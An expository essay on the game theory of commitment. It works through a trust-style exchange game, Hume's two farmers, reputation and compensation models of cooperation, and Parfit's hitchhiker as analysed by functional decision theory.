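# Strong, Weak and No Binding: How the Power to Commit, and Belief in It, Shapes Cooperation

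## What it means to bind your future actions

Binding yourself means settling now what you will do later, whatever you may then prefer. Economists and philosophers also call this commitment or precommitment. A borrower does it by signing an enforceable contract, and Odysseus did it by having his crew tie him to the mast. Binding removes options, but people who can bind themselves often get help that nobody would offer them otherwise.

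Two economists separately introduced the idea of binding your future actions around 1956. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treated it as a tactic for getting better terms from an opponent, while Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) treated it as a way for people to make themselves stick to a plan later. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory.

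### The exchange game

Suppose one person can help a colleague move house this month. If she does, the colleague can help her in return next month or stay at home. Each starts with 1 unit of whatever they care about. Helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the other person 3. If she declines to help, the game ends and both keep what they have, so the payoffs are (1, 1), with hers written first. If both help, the payoffs are (3, 3). If she helps and the colleague stays at home, the payoffs are (0, 4).

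The two players play once, with nobody watching, and each knows the payoffs and knows that the other knows them. The payoffs already include any concern either player has for the other.

Game theorists call this structure the trust game. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, traces the name to the economist David Kreps. The exact numbers matter little, and Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives the general form. The first mover does best if she helps and gets help back, and worst if she helps and gets nothing, while the second mover does best by taking help and returning none. Raub describes this as a one-sided Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In the trust game, only the second mover can cheat.

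The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last move and assumes that each player will do what is best for them at that point. The second mover moves last. Once he has been helped, he gets 3 if he returns the help and 4 if he stays at home, so he stays at home. The first mover can work this out in advance. She would get 0 by helping and 1 by not helping, so she does not help, and the game ends at (1, 1).

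Both players would have preferred (3, 3). A promise made beforehand changes nothing, because it leaves every payoff the same and the second mover will still face a choice between 3 and 4 when his turn comes. Being free to take the fourth unit leaves him 2 units worse off, because a first mover who can reason backward never gives him the chance.

### No binding, strong binding, weak binding and partial binding

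That is the result for an agent with no binding, meaning one that cannot bind itself and knows it. (The names for the levels of binding are working labels, not established terms.) In an example from Schelling, a kidnapper loses his nerve and would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to go to the police. Both want this deal, but they may search desperately for a way to make the promise binding and not find one.

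With strong binding, by contrast, an agent can guarantee now that it will later act as it now chooses, whatever it prefers by then. The philosopher Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes this as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. If the second mover publicly binds himself, before the game starts, to return any help he receives, he no longer has a choice between 3 and 4. The first mover compares 3 with 1 and helps, the second mover helps back, and the result is (3, 3). The second mover has good reason to bind himself, because he gets 3 instead of 1 and gives up only a payoff of 4 that he was never going to get.

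The second mover wants to be bound because of how it affects the first mover's choice, so a secret binding is useless to him. He prefers 4 to 3 at the start and still does at the end. Strotz studied a different case, a person whose priorities change over time, so that the plan that looked best yesterday no longer looks best today. Such a person can benefit from a secret binding, for example by locking money away to save more without telling anyone.

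With weak binding, the agent cannot bind itself but sincerely believes that it can. The second mover makes what he believes is an unbreakable commitment and honestly says so. If the first mover shares his belief, she helps. The next month, he finds that he is not bound and, like any unbound agent, chooses 4 over 3 by staying at home, so the game ends at (0, 4). If she does not share his belief, she stays at home and the game ends at (1, 1). This assumes that he reconsiders the choice when it comes. If he were so convinced he was bound that he never thought of staying at home, his belief would be enough to bind him, and he would return the help.

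For some purposes, a false belief in binding works as well as actual binding. Schelling imagines a cult in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, or are believed to be, without distinguishing the two. The distinction matters little in the bargains he has in mind. If a house buyer swears by this formula to pay no more than $16,000, and the seller believes him and gives in, nobody finds out whether he could have paid more. Threats work in the same way, since a successful threat does not have to be carried out. But in the exchange game, a promise that succeeds in getting the first mover to help does have to be carried out, and the difference between real and imagined binding is then 3 units for her.

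Most commitments in ordinary life are of a fourth kind, partial binding, in which the agent can break its commitment but suffers a penalty such as guilt, a fine or lost reputation. In the exchange game, the penalty has to exceed 1 to prevent cheating, because the second mover gets 4 minus the penalty if he cheats and 3 if he returns the help. With a penalty of 2, cheating would leave him with only 2, so he returns the help. The first mover sees this, so she helps him and the result is (3, 3) again. With a penalty of one half, he would still get 3.5 by cheating, so she would stay at home.

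Raub adds this to the game as an opening move, in which the second mover decides whether to put up a "hostage", something of value that he loses if he takes help and does not return it. The first mover sees his decision before she chooses. Cooperation is then an equilibrium whenever the hostage is worth more to him than what he could gain by cheating, which is 4 − 3 = 1 in the exchange game. Raub's example is an employer who pays for a new employee's training and fears that he will leave. The employee can sign a contract to repay the costs if he quits early. He can also buy a house near the office, which makes leaving expensive without a court having to enforce anything.

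In the simple version, the second mover would pledge something of enormous value as readily as something modest, since he never expects to lose it. Raub finds this implausible, and his fuller model avoids it by allowing for bad luck. The same reasoning applies to the exchange game. Suppose a second mover who has returned the help still has a one in ten chance of losing his forfeit, because a dispute over it goes against him, while a cheat always loses it. The forfeit must then be worth more than about 1.1 to keep him honest, but less than 20, because beyond that the expected loss exceeds the 2 units he gains from cooperating. Setting up the arrangement may also involve legal fees or lost flexibility, which he will accept only if they amount to less than those same 2 units.

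A large enough penalty can have the same effect as strong binding, as Schelling shows with the example of a house buyer. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather go without the house. However, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Promises are less vulnerable to this because only the other party in the bargain can release the promiser, and a first mover who has already spent her weekend carrying boxes has no wish to do so.

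### What the first mover has to go on

These cases involve three facts that are easy to confuse: what the second mover can do, what he believes he can do, and what the first mover believes about him. The table assumes that the second mover binds himself whenever he can and believes he can.

| Can he bind himself? | Does he believe he can? | Does she believe he can? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | (3, 3) |
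| Yes | Yes | No | (1, 1) |
| No | Yes | Yes | (0, 4) |
| No | Yes | No | (1, 1) |
| No | No | Yes | (0, 4) |
| No | No | No | (1, 1) |

Whether she helps depends on her belief, but she gets something back only if he can bind himself. In the table, his own belief does not change the payoffs once those two are fixed. An honest man who wrongly thinks he is bound leaves her with 0, as does the liar in the fifth row. His belief does matter in one case the table leaves out. A man who could bind himself but does not think he can will never try, so he gets the same result as the unbound man.

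A sincere promiser expects to keep his promise, while a reliable one will in fact keep it. Strong binding, once used, makes a promiser both, while weak binding makes him sincere without making him reliable. A promiser can also be reliable but insincere, as when he promises in bad faith and then finds that the penalty for backing out is larger than he had thought. The first mover's payoff depends only on reliability, but when she meets a promiser she mostly observes sincerity, which a weakly bound agent also has. Schelling notes that true things are generally easier to prove than false ones. This gives her some protection if she asks for the contract or the deposit, but little if she only asks whether he means it.

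A promise is credible when others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep it. How good the reason must be depends on the payoffs. Let p be the chance that the second mover returns the help. Helping gives the first mover 3 with chance p and 0 otherwise, an average of 3p, while staying at home gives her 1. She should therefore help when 3p is greater than 1, or p is greater than 1/3.

James sets out a rule by the sociologist Coleman that gives the same figure. Under this rule, a person should trust when the possible gain, weighted by its chance, exceeds the possible loss, weighted by its chance. Her gain is 2 and her loss is 1, so the condition is 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) report the general formula for this threshold from earlier experimental work. It is the payoff from not trusting minus the payoff from trusting and being let down, divided by the difference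 between the best and worst payoffs. Here that is (1 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

The one-third threshold is low. Suppose the first mover meets people who all say they are bound, some of them wrongly, and she cannot tell which. If 40 per cent really are bound, helping brings her 1.2 on average, more than the 1 she gets by not helping, so she should help even though most of those she helps will let her down. If the share falls to 30 per cent, helping brings her 0.9 and she should stop. The people who could have kept their word then get 1 instead of 3, through no fault of their own. James makes the related point that an agent may be trustworthy in all circumstances and still not be trusted because of how others perceive him. James also complains that such models take the probability as given and do not explain where it comes from. The levels of binding partly explain it, since p is the chance that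 the person is strongly bound or faces a penalty above 1 for breaking his word.

### Conditional and unconditional commitments

The second mover in these examples commits himself to return help if he receives it. This is a conditional commitment, because what he commits to do depends on what others do or have committed to do. An unconditional commitment fixes the act regardless of what others do, and it would be a mistake in the exchange game. If the game continued after the first mover stayed at home, the second mover could still help her. By the same arithmetic as before, his help would leave her with 4 and him with 0. If he has bound himself to help whatever she does, she gets 3 by helping him and 4 by staying at home, so she stays at home.

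The kind of commitment an agent needs depends on the game, and Schelling works through several small ones. When two parties must choose between two agreements and each prefers a different one, an unconditional commitment is enough, and whoever makes it first wins. To deter someone, a party has to commit to a response that depends on what the other does. Some games require both a promise and a threat. In the exchange game, the second mover needs to bind only his promise to help if the first mover does. He also in effect threatens to refuse if she does not help, but this needs no binding because he would refuse in that case anyway.

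Who has the power to bind themselves also matters. In a similar game of Schelling's, only one party needs to be able to commit, because the other can then safely move first. If both must act at the same moment, both need the power. A first mover would gain nothing by binding herself to help an unbound second mover, who would take the help and keep his 4. Two parties' conditions can also be incompatible. If a merchant ships only after payment and a customer pays only after delivery, they will never trade, even though each is being prudent.

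### Extra options or extra willpower

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, the philosopher Meacham (2010) distinguishes two rather different meanings of "being able to bind oneself." He defines it generally as the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future plan of action, and he asks whether an agent's lack of this ability excuses a theory of rational choice for the bad results the theory can lead to.

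On the first reading, an agent that can bind itself has extra acts to choose from. The game can be drawn as a tree, with a fork at each decision and an outcome at the end of each branch. For every plan the agent could follow through the tree, it now has an extra act at the start that leads straight to that plan's outcome. Meacham also allows acts that bind only some later choices, which in effect remove some branches and leave the rest. The second mover's commitment is of this kind, since it removes the branch on which he takes help and stays at home but leaves the first mover's choice open.

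On the second reading, the tree stays the same, but the agent can now form a plan and always carry it out. At his last choice, the second mover can still take either 3 or 4, and he takes 3 because that was the plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice, which means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it, even though another act now looks better.

The two readings give the same payoffs in the exchange game, but they require different things of the agent. Standard decision theory tells an agent to choose, at each point, the act with the highest expected value. Meacham argues that an agent who always follows this theory gains nothing from binding by willpower. If its plan agrees with the theory at every step, it would have done the same without any special resolve. If the plan goes against the theory at some step, the agent cannot carry it out and still follow the theory. Returning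 the help when 4 is available goes against the theory in this way. So the second mover can reach (3, 3) by acquiring an extra option and remain an ordinary maximiser throughout, but to reach it by willpower he has to stop being one, at least temporarily. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since, as Meacham concedes, one might describe an iron will as another way of having the extra option.

The distinction also matters for weak binding. People can be wrong about contracts, and may discover too late that no court will enforce one, but both parties can at least read a contract beforehand. Resolve is harder to inspect. The first mover cannot see the second mover's resolve, and the second mover thinks he can see it but is relying mostly on his own confidence.

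## Hume's two farmers, who cannot bind themselves

In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume describes two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help at harvest, but neither feels any kindness towards the other, and both know it. The farmer whose corn ripens second would have to help first, and she expects that her neighbour would not help her the next day. She leaves him to labour alone, he does the same to her, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security."

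This is the exchange game. The later farmer moves first, and the earlier farmer moves second, when his own corn is already in the barn. With the same payoffs as before, both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The only difference is that the farmers' game continues if the later farmer refuses to help. In the tree shown in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the earlier farmer still chooses the next day whether to help her. The outcome is the same, because helping a neighbour who has not helped him would leave him with 0 instead of 1.

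### Why a bare promise changes nothing

The earlier farmer could try promising. Hume asks what mental act could bind a promiser, and rejects each candidate. A resolution to help imposes no obligation. A desire to help is unnecessary, because people can bind themselves to things they openly dislike doing. Willing the act itself is impossible, because the will affects only present actions and a promise concerns the future. That leaves willing the obligation, which Hume considers absurd. He thinks obligations depend on how people feel about an act, and that nobody can change those feelings just by deciding to.

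In the terms used here, Hume denies that any act of mind gives people strong binding. He adds that two people who had never lived in society could not make promises even if they could see each other's thoughts. If the later farmer looked into her neighbour's mind, she might find a genuine resolution to help her, but nothing that would make it last until tomorrow.

One can accept the conclusion about the farmers without accepting this psychology. The promise does not change the earlier farmer's payoffs, and he would make it whatever he intended to do, since her help makes him better off whether or not he returns it. So if both know that he cannot bind himself, she learns nothing from his promise.

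Hume answers that promising is a human invention. People discover that they would all gain if they could give each other some security, so they settle on a form of words to provide it. Anyone who uses the words expresses a resolution and also accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to perform. The penalty supplies the new motive that the resolution could not. In *Notes on Hume’s Treatise*, Mattey also reads the words as a way to enforce the resolution. Friends don't need them, because they do each other services out of affection.

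This is partial binding, since a promiser who fails to perform loses credit. It also makes the promiser's sincerity largely irrelevant. For Hume, a man who says the words while secretly intending not to perform is as bound as anyone else, but a man who is plainly joking or does not know what the words mean is not bound. People first keep promises out of self-interest, and moral feeling later adds a second motive.

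It is less clear why a single breach should do so much damage. Sugden (2021), in *Hume’s experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, finds two arguments in the *Treatise*: that any breach may bring down the whole practice of promising, and that other people will stop dealing with the person who broke his word. The first is hard to reconcile with the claim that the practice grew up gradually because, as Sugden points out, something so fragile is unlikely to have resulted from slow evolution. The second is easier to test, starting with the case in which only the cheated neighbour can stop dealing with the cheat.

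### The same two farmers every year

Suppose the farmers face the same choice every year, and the later farmer helps for as long as her neighbour has always returned the help. After one breach she never helps again. Let d be the weight that the earlier farmer puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. If he always returns the help, he gets 3 every year, which is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

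If he cheats, he gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth

4 + d + d² + … = 4 + d/(1 − d).

He keeps returning the help if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3d, so d must be at least 1/3. If d is 1/2, honesty is worth 6 and cheating 5, so he returns the help. If d is 1/5, honesty is worth 3.75 and cheating 4.25, so he cheats.

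Above the threshold the farmers have a self-enforcing agreement, which both keep because either would be worse off breaking it. A farmer who cheats gains 1 unit now but loses future help, which leaves him 2 units worse off in every later year. That loss is worth 2d/(1 − d) today, or 2 units when the weight d is one half. No outsider has to impose it, because once the later farmer expects no help in return, her best choice is to stay at home.

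As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the weight can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be another round. A farmer who values next year's corn at nine tenths of this year's, and thinks it only an even chance that both of them will still be farming there, has a combined weight of 0.45 and will stay honest. (The threshold matches the one-third chance of a return that made helping worthwhile for the first mover, but only because of the payoffs chosen. If cheating paid 5 instead of 4, the weight needed would rise to one half and the first mover's threshold would stay where it was.)

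Meeting again makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each farmer expects the other to stay at home every year, staying at home is the best reply, so that arrangement also enforces itself. According to one of game theory's folk theorems, endlessly repeated play can settle at any rate of mutual cooperation from none to complete. Two farmers who have lost their harvests for twenty years may therefore be reasoning correctly. They lack a shared expectation that help will be returned, which a recognised form of words could help to create.

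Cooperation also depends on there being no known last harvest. Suppose the earlier farmer has sold his land, and both know that the tenth harvest from now will be his last. In the tenth year he has nothing to lose, so he would take 4 over 3, and she will not help. She will stay at home that year whatever he does in the ninth, so he would cheat in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so she never helps.

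Real people do not behave like this. In long games of known length, they play much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Critics object that the argument requires the later farmer to keep believing that her neighbour will cheat in the tenth year even after he has returned her help nine times. Each must also be certain that the other reasons in this way, and so on. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small doubt is enough to change the result. Two rational players can cooperate until near the end if one of them wrongly thinks the other may be committed to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In a single exchange, the first mover loses by wrongly believing that her partner is bound. Over ten harvests, such a belief could leave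 both farmers better off in most years, although she may still lose at the end.

### When other people find out

Hume's farmer returns a neighbour's service to keep up good relations "with me or with others," and those others may still be there after the neighbour has moved away.

Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, worked out when this is enough. In his model, members of a community meet in changing pairs, and each can keep an agreement, cheat, or refuse to deal. Under his "Humean strategy", a member keeps agreements with everyone in good standing and refuses to deal with anyone else. A member loses good standing by cheating someone who has it or by dealing with someone who has lost it. This strategy is an equilibrium if everybody always learns who has lost good standing and cares enough about the future. With the exchange game's payoffs fitted to his model and everyone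 paired in every round, the weight they need to put on the future is again 1/3, as if the cheat had to face the same neighbour each year.

He then allowed for breaches that go unnoticed. If the community discovers a breach with probability q, the expected forfeit shrinks in proportion, and with the same payoffs the weight must be at least 1/(1 + 2q). This threshold rises to one half when half of all breaches are discovered, and to about 0.83 when only one in ten is.

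These results assume some public mechanism, such as an announcement that everyone hears and knows everyone else has heard. Vanderschraaf used computer simulations to test whether private gossip could replace it. He filled 70 per cent of a 2,500-cell grid with players, half of them Humeans and half cheats. Humeans who made an agreement also swapped blacklists with their partners. When all the lists were honest, bad reputations spread quickly and the cheats did far worse over 500 rounds, as in an earlier model. Then he let the cheats lie by adding their own victims to the lists they passed on. Other Humeans began to shun those victims and so never heard their warnings. The cheats did much better than before, and Vanderschraaf concludes that private communication alone cannot effectively deter them.

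The promise itself plays a larger part in the model in *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025). A hundred simulated agents play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, with both agents choosing at the same time. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by b. Before each game, both agents indicate whether they are willing to commit to cooperating. The commitment takes effect only if both are willing, and setting it up lowers each agent's payoff. Either agent can still defect after committing.

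Every agent watches every game and keeps its own opinion of every other agent, either good or bad. Under a joint commitment, an agent earns a good opinion by cooperating and a bad one by defecting. Observers ignore what happens without a commitment. Each observer sometimes mistakes cooperation for defection or the reverse, independently of the others. In the standard setting, this happens in 1 per cent of cases.

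An agent may commit always, never or only with partners it thinks good, and it may cooperate always, never or only under a commitment. This makes nine strategies. Agents tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally switch strategy at random. Krellner and Han started their runs from what they considered the hardest position, with nobody committing or cooperating. Cooperation still rose above 70 per cent in almost every case where b − 1 exceeded the set-up cost. In the exchange game b is 3, so the set-up cost would have to be less than 2, each party's gain from a completed exchange.

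At moderate benefits, the most common strategy was to commit only with partners of good reputation and to cooperate only under a commitment, but it never took over completely. Trusting agents, who committed with everybody, did slightly better among honest partners because they never turned one away by mistake. Their presence helped fakers, who commit and then defect. When Krellner and Han raised the benefit b from 5.5 to 9.5 with a set-up cost of 1, both trusting agents and fakers became more common, and cooperation fell somewhat.

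Joint commitment also solves a problem in earlier models of reputation, where someone who refuses to help a known cheat can look bad to an observer who thinks well of the cheat. With joint commitment, an agent that distrusts its partner can decline to commit without hurting its reputation.

Observers in the model judge agents by their actions and don't know their intentions. An agent with weak binding that sincerely believed in its commitment and then defected would get the same reputation as a faker. This fits Hume's view that a secret intention does not alter a promise. It also means that reputation could protect later partners from an honest but unreliable promiser, though only after it had defected on an earlier one.

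Krellner and Han assume that everyone sees every game and nobody is wrong about whether a commitment was in force. They leave open whether cooperation would survive without these assumptions. Vanderschraaf's lying cheats give some reason to doubt that it would, although his simulations had no public commitments for observers to rely on.

### Compensation agreed beforehand

Even if the two farmers will never meet again and nobody else will hear that one cheated, they can agree in advance on what a cheat must pay. Han, Pereira and Santos (2012) tested this in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, using a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma that deliberately left out repetition and reputation. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

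Some players in the model propose a commitment before every game, at a small cost, ε. If the partner declines, the two do not play, and the proposer loses only ε. If the partner accepts and then defects, he pays the proposer compensation, δ. The other players either always cooperate without proposing, always defect and decline commitments, or accept commitments and break them.

With a proposal cost of 0.05 and compensation of 4, a population of 100 was all proposers 77 per cent of the time, all open defectors 19 per cent of the time, and in each of the other two states 2 per cent of the time. Proposers never took over permanently because plain cooperators, who accept commitments without paying to propose them, do about as well as the proposers around them and can replace them by chance. Defectors then exploit the plain cooperators until proposers return and drive the defectors out.

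Han and colleagues also derived how large the compensation must be. Write T for the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and S for being cheated, and set the payoff from mutual defection at 0. In a large population, proposers have the advantage over fakers when δ is greater than both

(T − R − S)/2 + 3ε/4 and (T − R − 2S)/3 + 5ε/6.

To compete successfully with open defectors, they also need ε to be below 2R/5. In the example, this means compensation above about 1.04 and a proposal cost below 0.4. The exchange game gives the same 1.04 at the same proposal cost, once its payoffs are lowered by 1 so that the payoff without a deal is 0. That is only slightly more than the 1 unit that simple partial binding required.

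Compensation has an advantage over ordinary punishment because the victim receives a payment that both sides accepted in advance, whereas punishers usually lose something by punishing. But the model simply transfers δ from the cheat to the victim. Krellner and Han object that a defector will be reluctant to pay, so the scheme may need a powerful authority behind it. Without one, the earlier farmer's promise to pay 2 units if he fails to help is no more credible than his promise to help. He can avoid this problem by handing over a deposit before the other farmer starts work, as long as whoever holds it is reliable.

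Hume's farmers can also stay at home. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) kept the same four payoffs and added an exit option, which gives both players a fixed payoff between 0 and 1 if either takes it. Two players who both accept a commitment each lose some payoff, but the commitment is non-binding and there is no penalty for breaking it.

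The option to leave made players slightly more willing to accept commitments, but almost none of them then cooperated. Once commitments had any cost, cooperation fell close to zero, and leaving became the usual choice as its payoff rose. Like Hume's farmers, the players failed to cooperate, here because they accepted an agreement and then took a safe payoff rather than risk relying on it.

Song and Han tested rewards from an institution as a remedy, with no compensation passing between the players. When exit was worth 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 for committed players who cooperated was enough to turn a population of defectors into one of cooperators. A looser rule, which rewarded any committed player who did not defect, also raised cooperation, but it let players commit, leave and still collect the reward. Even so, it made the population better off overall when exit paid well and the reward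 budget was small. More cooperation did not always mean more welfare under either rule, because high commitment costs could outweigh what the cooperators gained.

### What a single anonymous meeting lacks

Repetition, reputation and compensation all give the earlier farmer's choice a consequence after the harvest. This requires someone to find out what he did, know who he is, and be able and willing to act on it. The consequence must also outweigh his gain from cheating, and the later farmer must have reason to expect all this before she starts work. If the two are strangers who meet once and nobody is watching, there is no one to penalize him.

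Most dealings fall somewhere between the village and the anonymous meeting, so people can sometimes break their word safely. Sugden discusses the "sensible knave" in Hume's later *Enquiries*, who usually keeps his word but breaks it whenever he can do so safely. Hume replies that knaves misjudge which occasions are safe and end up losing everyone's trust. This is a sound warning to careless knaves, but it doesn't give a knave who judges well any reason to be honest when he really is unobserved.

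In the *Treatise*, Hume turns to government instead, because people overvalue what is close at hand. In the repeated game, this amounts to a low d at the moment of temptation. Sugden argues that the case for government holds even without this weakness, as long as people are sometimes tempted, for whatever reason, and each gains when the others cannot give in. On his reading, each person lets the government hold him to his agreements if it holds everyone else to theirs. This is a conditional commitment, and it covers only cases where the government can find out who broke an agreement.

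Beyond that point, any reason to return the help has to come from the agent himself. The philosopher David Gauthier, who also discussed the two farmers, looked for that reason in a disposition to cooperate. Song and Han note that laboratory experiments consistently find more cooperation after players make commitments, even non-binding ones, which is some evidence that people have such a reason.

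## Parfit's hitchhiker, whose promise must be believed

Hume thought that two people who could see each other's thoughts still could not bind themselves by promising. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) described a meeting between strangers in which one can almost see the other's thoughts. A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver there and promises her a great reward if she takes him home, but he cannot pay until they arrive. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He is also "never self-denying", so he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying her would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. She can tell this and doesn't take him, so he spends the night in the desert.

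This is the exchange game again, with the same payoffs and the driver moving first. Suppose she and the hitchhiker will never meet again and nobody else will hear what he did. The only difference is that she can check whether he means what he says.

Parfit considers whether the traveller could simply decide, in the desert, to keep his promise, since that decision would get him home. He replies that the traveller cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. To make the decision, the traveller would have to believe that he will sometimes act against his own interests. Parfit then assumes that the traveller would not believe this unless it was true. In the terms used here, this assumption rules out weak binding.

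### The forum version

The case is now better known as Parfit's hitchhiker, in a version that circulates on web forums about decision theory. In Yudkowsky's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is dying of thirst, and the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine when they reach town. (An earlier wording on the forum LessWrong set the price at $100.) Both are perfectly selfish. The traveller no longer has a telltale blush, but the driver is now Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent his career studying facial expressions. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, and being left in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

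The two versions also have different purposes. Parfit was examining the theory that each person's supremely rational aim is for his own life to go as well as possible. The stranded man shows that someone who never acts against this aim can achieve it less well than someone who sometimes does. Parfit denies that this refutes the theory, because the theory also implies that the man should make himself trustworthy if he can. The forum version tests rival theories of rational choice by comparing what a follower of each would do at the cash machine.

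Yudkowsky lets the driver ask follow-up questions, such as whether the traveller has thought through what he will do in town. Such questions would expose a man who was avoiding the subject, but not one who had thought about it carefully and reached the wrong answer.

### Who gets a ride

In the desert, a traveller with strong binding commits himself to paying the driver. He tells her so, she sees that he is telling the truth, and she takes him to town, where he pays. Each gets a payoff of 3.

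A traveller with no binding knows that he will keep the money. If he promises to pay, the driver sees that he is lying, and if he admits that he won't, she has no reason to take him. Either way, both get 1. He would do better if he mistakenly believed that he would pay, because his promise would then be sincere.

A traveller with weak binding makes what he believes is an unbreakable commitment to pay the driver. She looks for signs of a lie and finds none, because he isn't lying, so she takes him to town. At the cash machine he finds that he is not bound and keeps the money, so he gets 4 and she gets 0.

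The driver needs the traveller to be reliable, but she can only check whether he is sincere. In the usual versions of the story, a sincere traveller is also reliable because he knows himself. Parfit assumes this self-knowledge outright, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume that their agents are smart enough to know what they would do on arriving in town.

This assumption lets them describe the driver in two ways. They first introduce her as someone who detects lies, but later she rescues the traveller if and only if she predicts that he will pay. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise takes Parfit's "transparency" to mean that other people can predict the agent. The two descriptions are equivalent for a traveller who knows whether he will pay. They lead to opposite results for a weak binder, because a driver who can predict his behaviour leaves him in the desert, while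 one who can only detect lies gives him a ride.

### A desert full of sincere travellers

Suppose that many travellers break down in this desert and that the driver never makes a mistake about who is lying. She turns away everyone who knows he cannot bind himself. The rest are all sincere. Let s be the number of strong binders and w the number of weak binders. A sincere traveller then pays with probability s/(s + w). As before, helping is worthwhile when the chance of a return is above one third, so the driver should stop when

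s/(s + w) > 1/3, which simplifies to w < 2s.

She should therefore stop for travellers she believes as long as there are fewer than two weak binders for every strong one. Say that 30 of every 100 travellers are strong binders, 50 are weak binders and 20 know that they cannot bind themselves. Of the 80 she would believe, 30 will pay, so she gets 1.125 on average and should stop. Now suppose that 15 of the other 20 wrongly come to believe that they can bind themselves. She would then believe 95 travellers, but still only 30 would pay. Her average would fall to about 0.95, and she should not stop for any of them.

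Nobody has become less honest, and there are as many reliable travellers as before. Yet each strong binder now gets 1 instead of 3, and each of the original 50 weak binders gets 1 instead of 4. The new believers get 1, as they did at the start. Drivers believed the weak binders only because the strong binders kept their promises, and once there were too many weak binders, drivers stopped believing either group.

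As long as drivers still offer rides, weak binders do better than strong ones, because they get the ride and keep the money. If travellers tended to copy whoever did best, weak binding would spread until drivers stopped offering rides, much as trusting partners sustained fakers in Krellner and Han's simulations. Experience works against this, because a weak binder who has kept the money once, and recognises that he would probably do so again, cannot sincerely promise to pay the next time he is stranded. This protects later drivers but not the first.

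Better lie detection would not help her much either. Suppose that she misreads 1 per cent of travellers, in both directions, and that n travellers who know they cannot bind themselves try lying to her. The condition for stopping becomes

w + n/99 < 2s.

One weak binder harms her prospects as much as 99 deliberate liars. Improving her accuracy would shrink the n/99 term but would not change w. To screen out weak binders, she would need evidence about what they will do, such as whether they kept earlier promises, or a watch left as a deposit.

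### What to do at the cash machine

Now suppose the traveller knows himself and has just arrived in town. To decide whether to pay, he has to imagine what would happen if he did and if he didn't. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) presents the main decision theories as different ways of constructing these imagined worlds.

A follower of causal decision theory compares his options by imagining changes only to his act and its effects. The driver has already brought him to town whether or not he pays, and paying would leave him $1,000 poorer, so he keeps the money.

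A follower of evidential decision theory chooses the act he would be most pleased to learn that he had performed. In the desert, he would be glad to learn that he was going to pay, because that would suggest that the driver will believe him. In town, he already knows that she believed him, so learning that he was about to pay would tell him only that he was about to lose $1,000. He therefore keeps the money too. Both men could work this out in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves both of them to die.

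Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a different result. Someone who follows it asks which output of his decision procedure would have the best results, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including other people's accurate predictions of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the traveller and the driver to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other stays the same. Similarly, when the traveller imagines refusing to pay, he also imagines that the driver saw the refusal coming.

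With their figures, and assuming that he promises to pay in either case, a procedure that results in paying has an expected value of

0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.

A decision procedure that leads him to refuse gets him a free ride 1 per cent of the time and leaves him in the desert the other 99 per cent, for an expected value of −$990,000. He therefore pays, reasoning that his payment and the driver's judgment of him both depend on how he makes decisions. He does not think that paying now changes what happened in the desert.

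As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, this requires reasoning about impossibilities, which is the main unsolved difficulty. If the hitchhiker's procedure results in paying, it does so as a matter of logic, so a world in which the same procedure results in refusing is as impossible as one in which 6288 and 1048 have a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares have no satisfactory general account of how to reason about such worlds, although they point out that people manage to think about how others will predict them.

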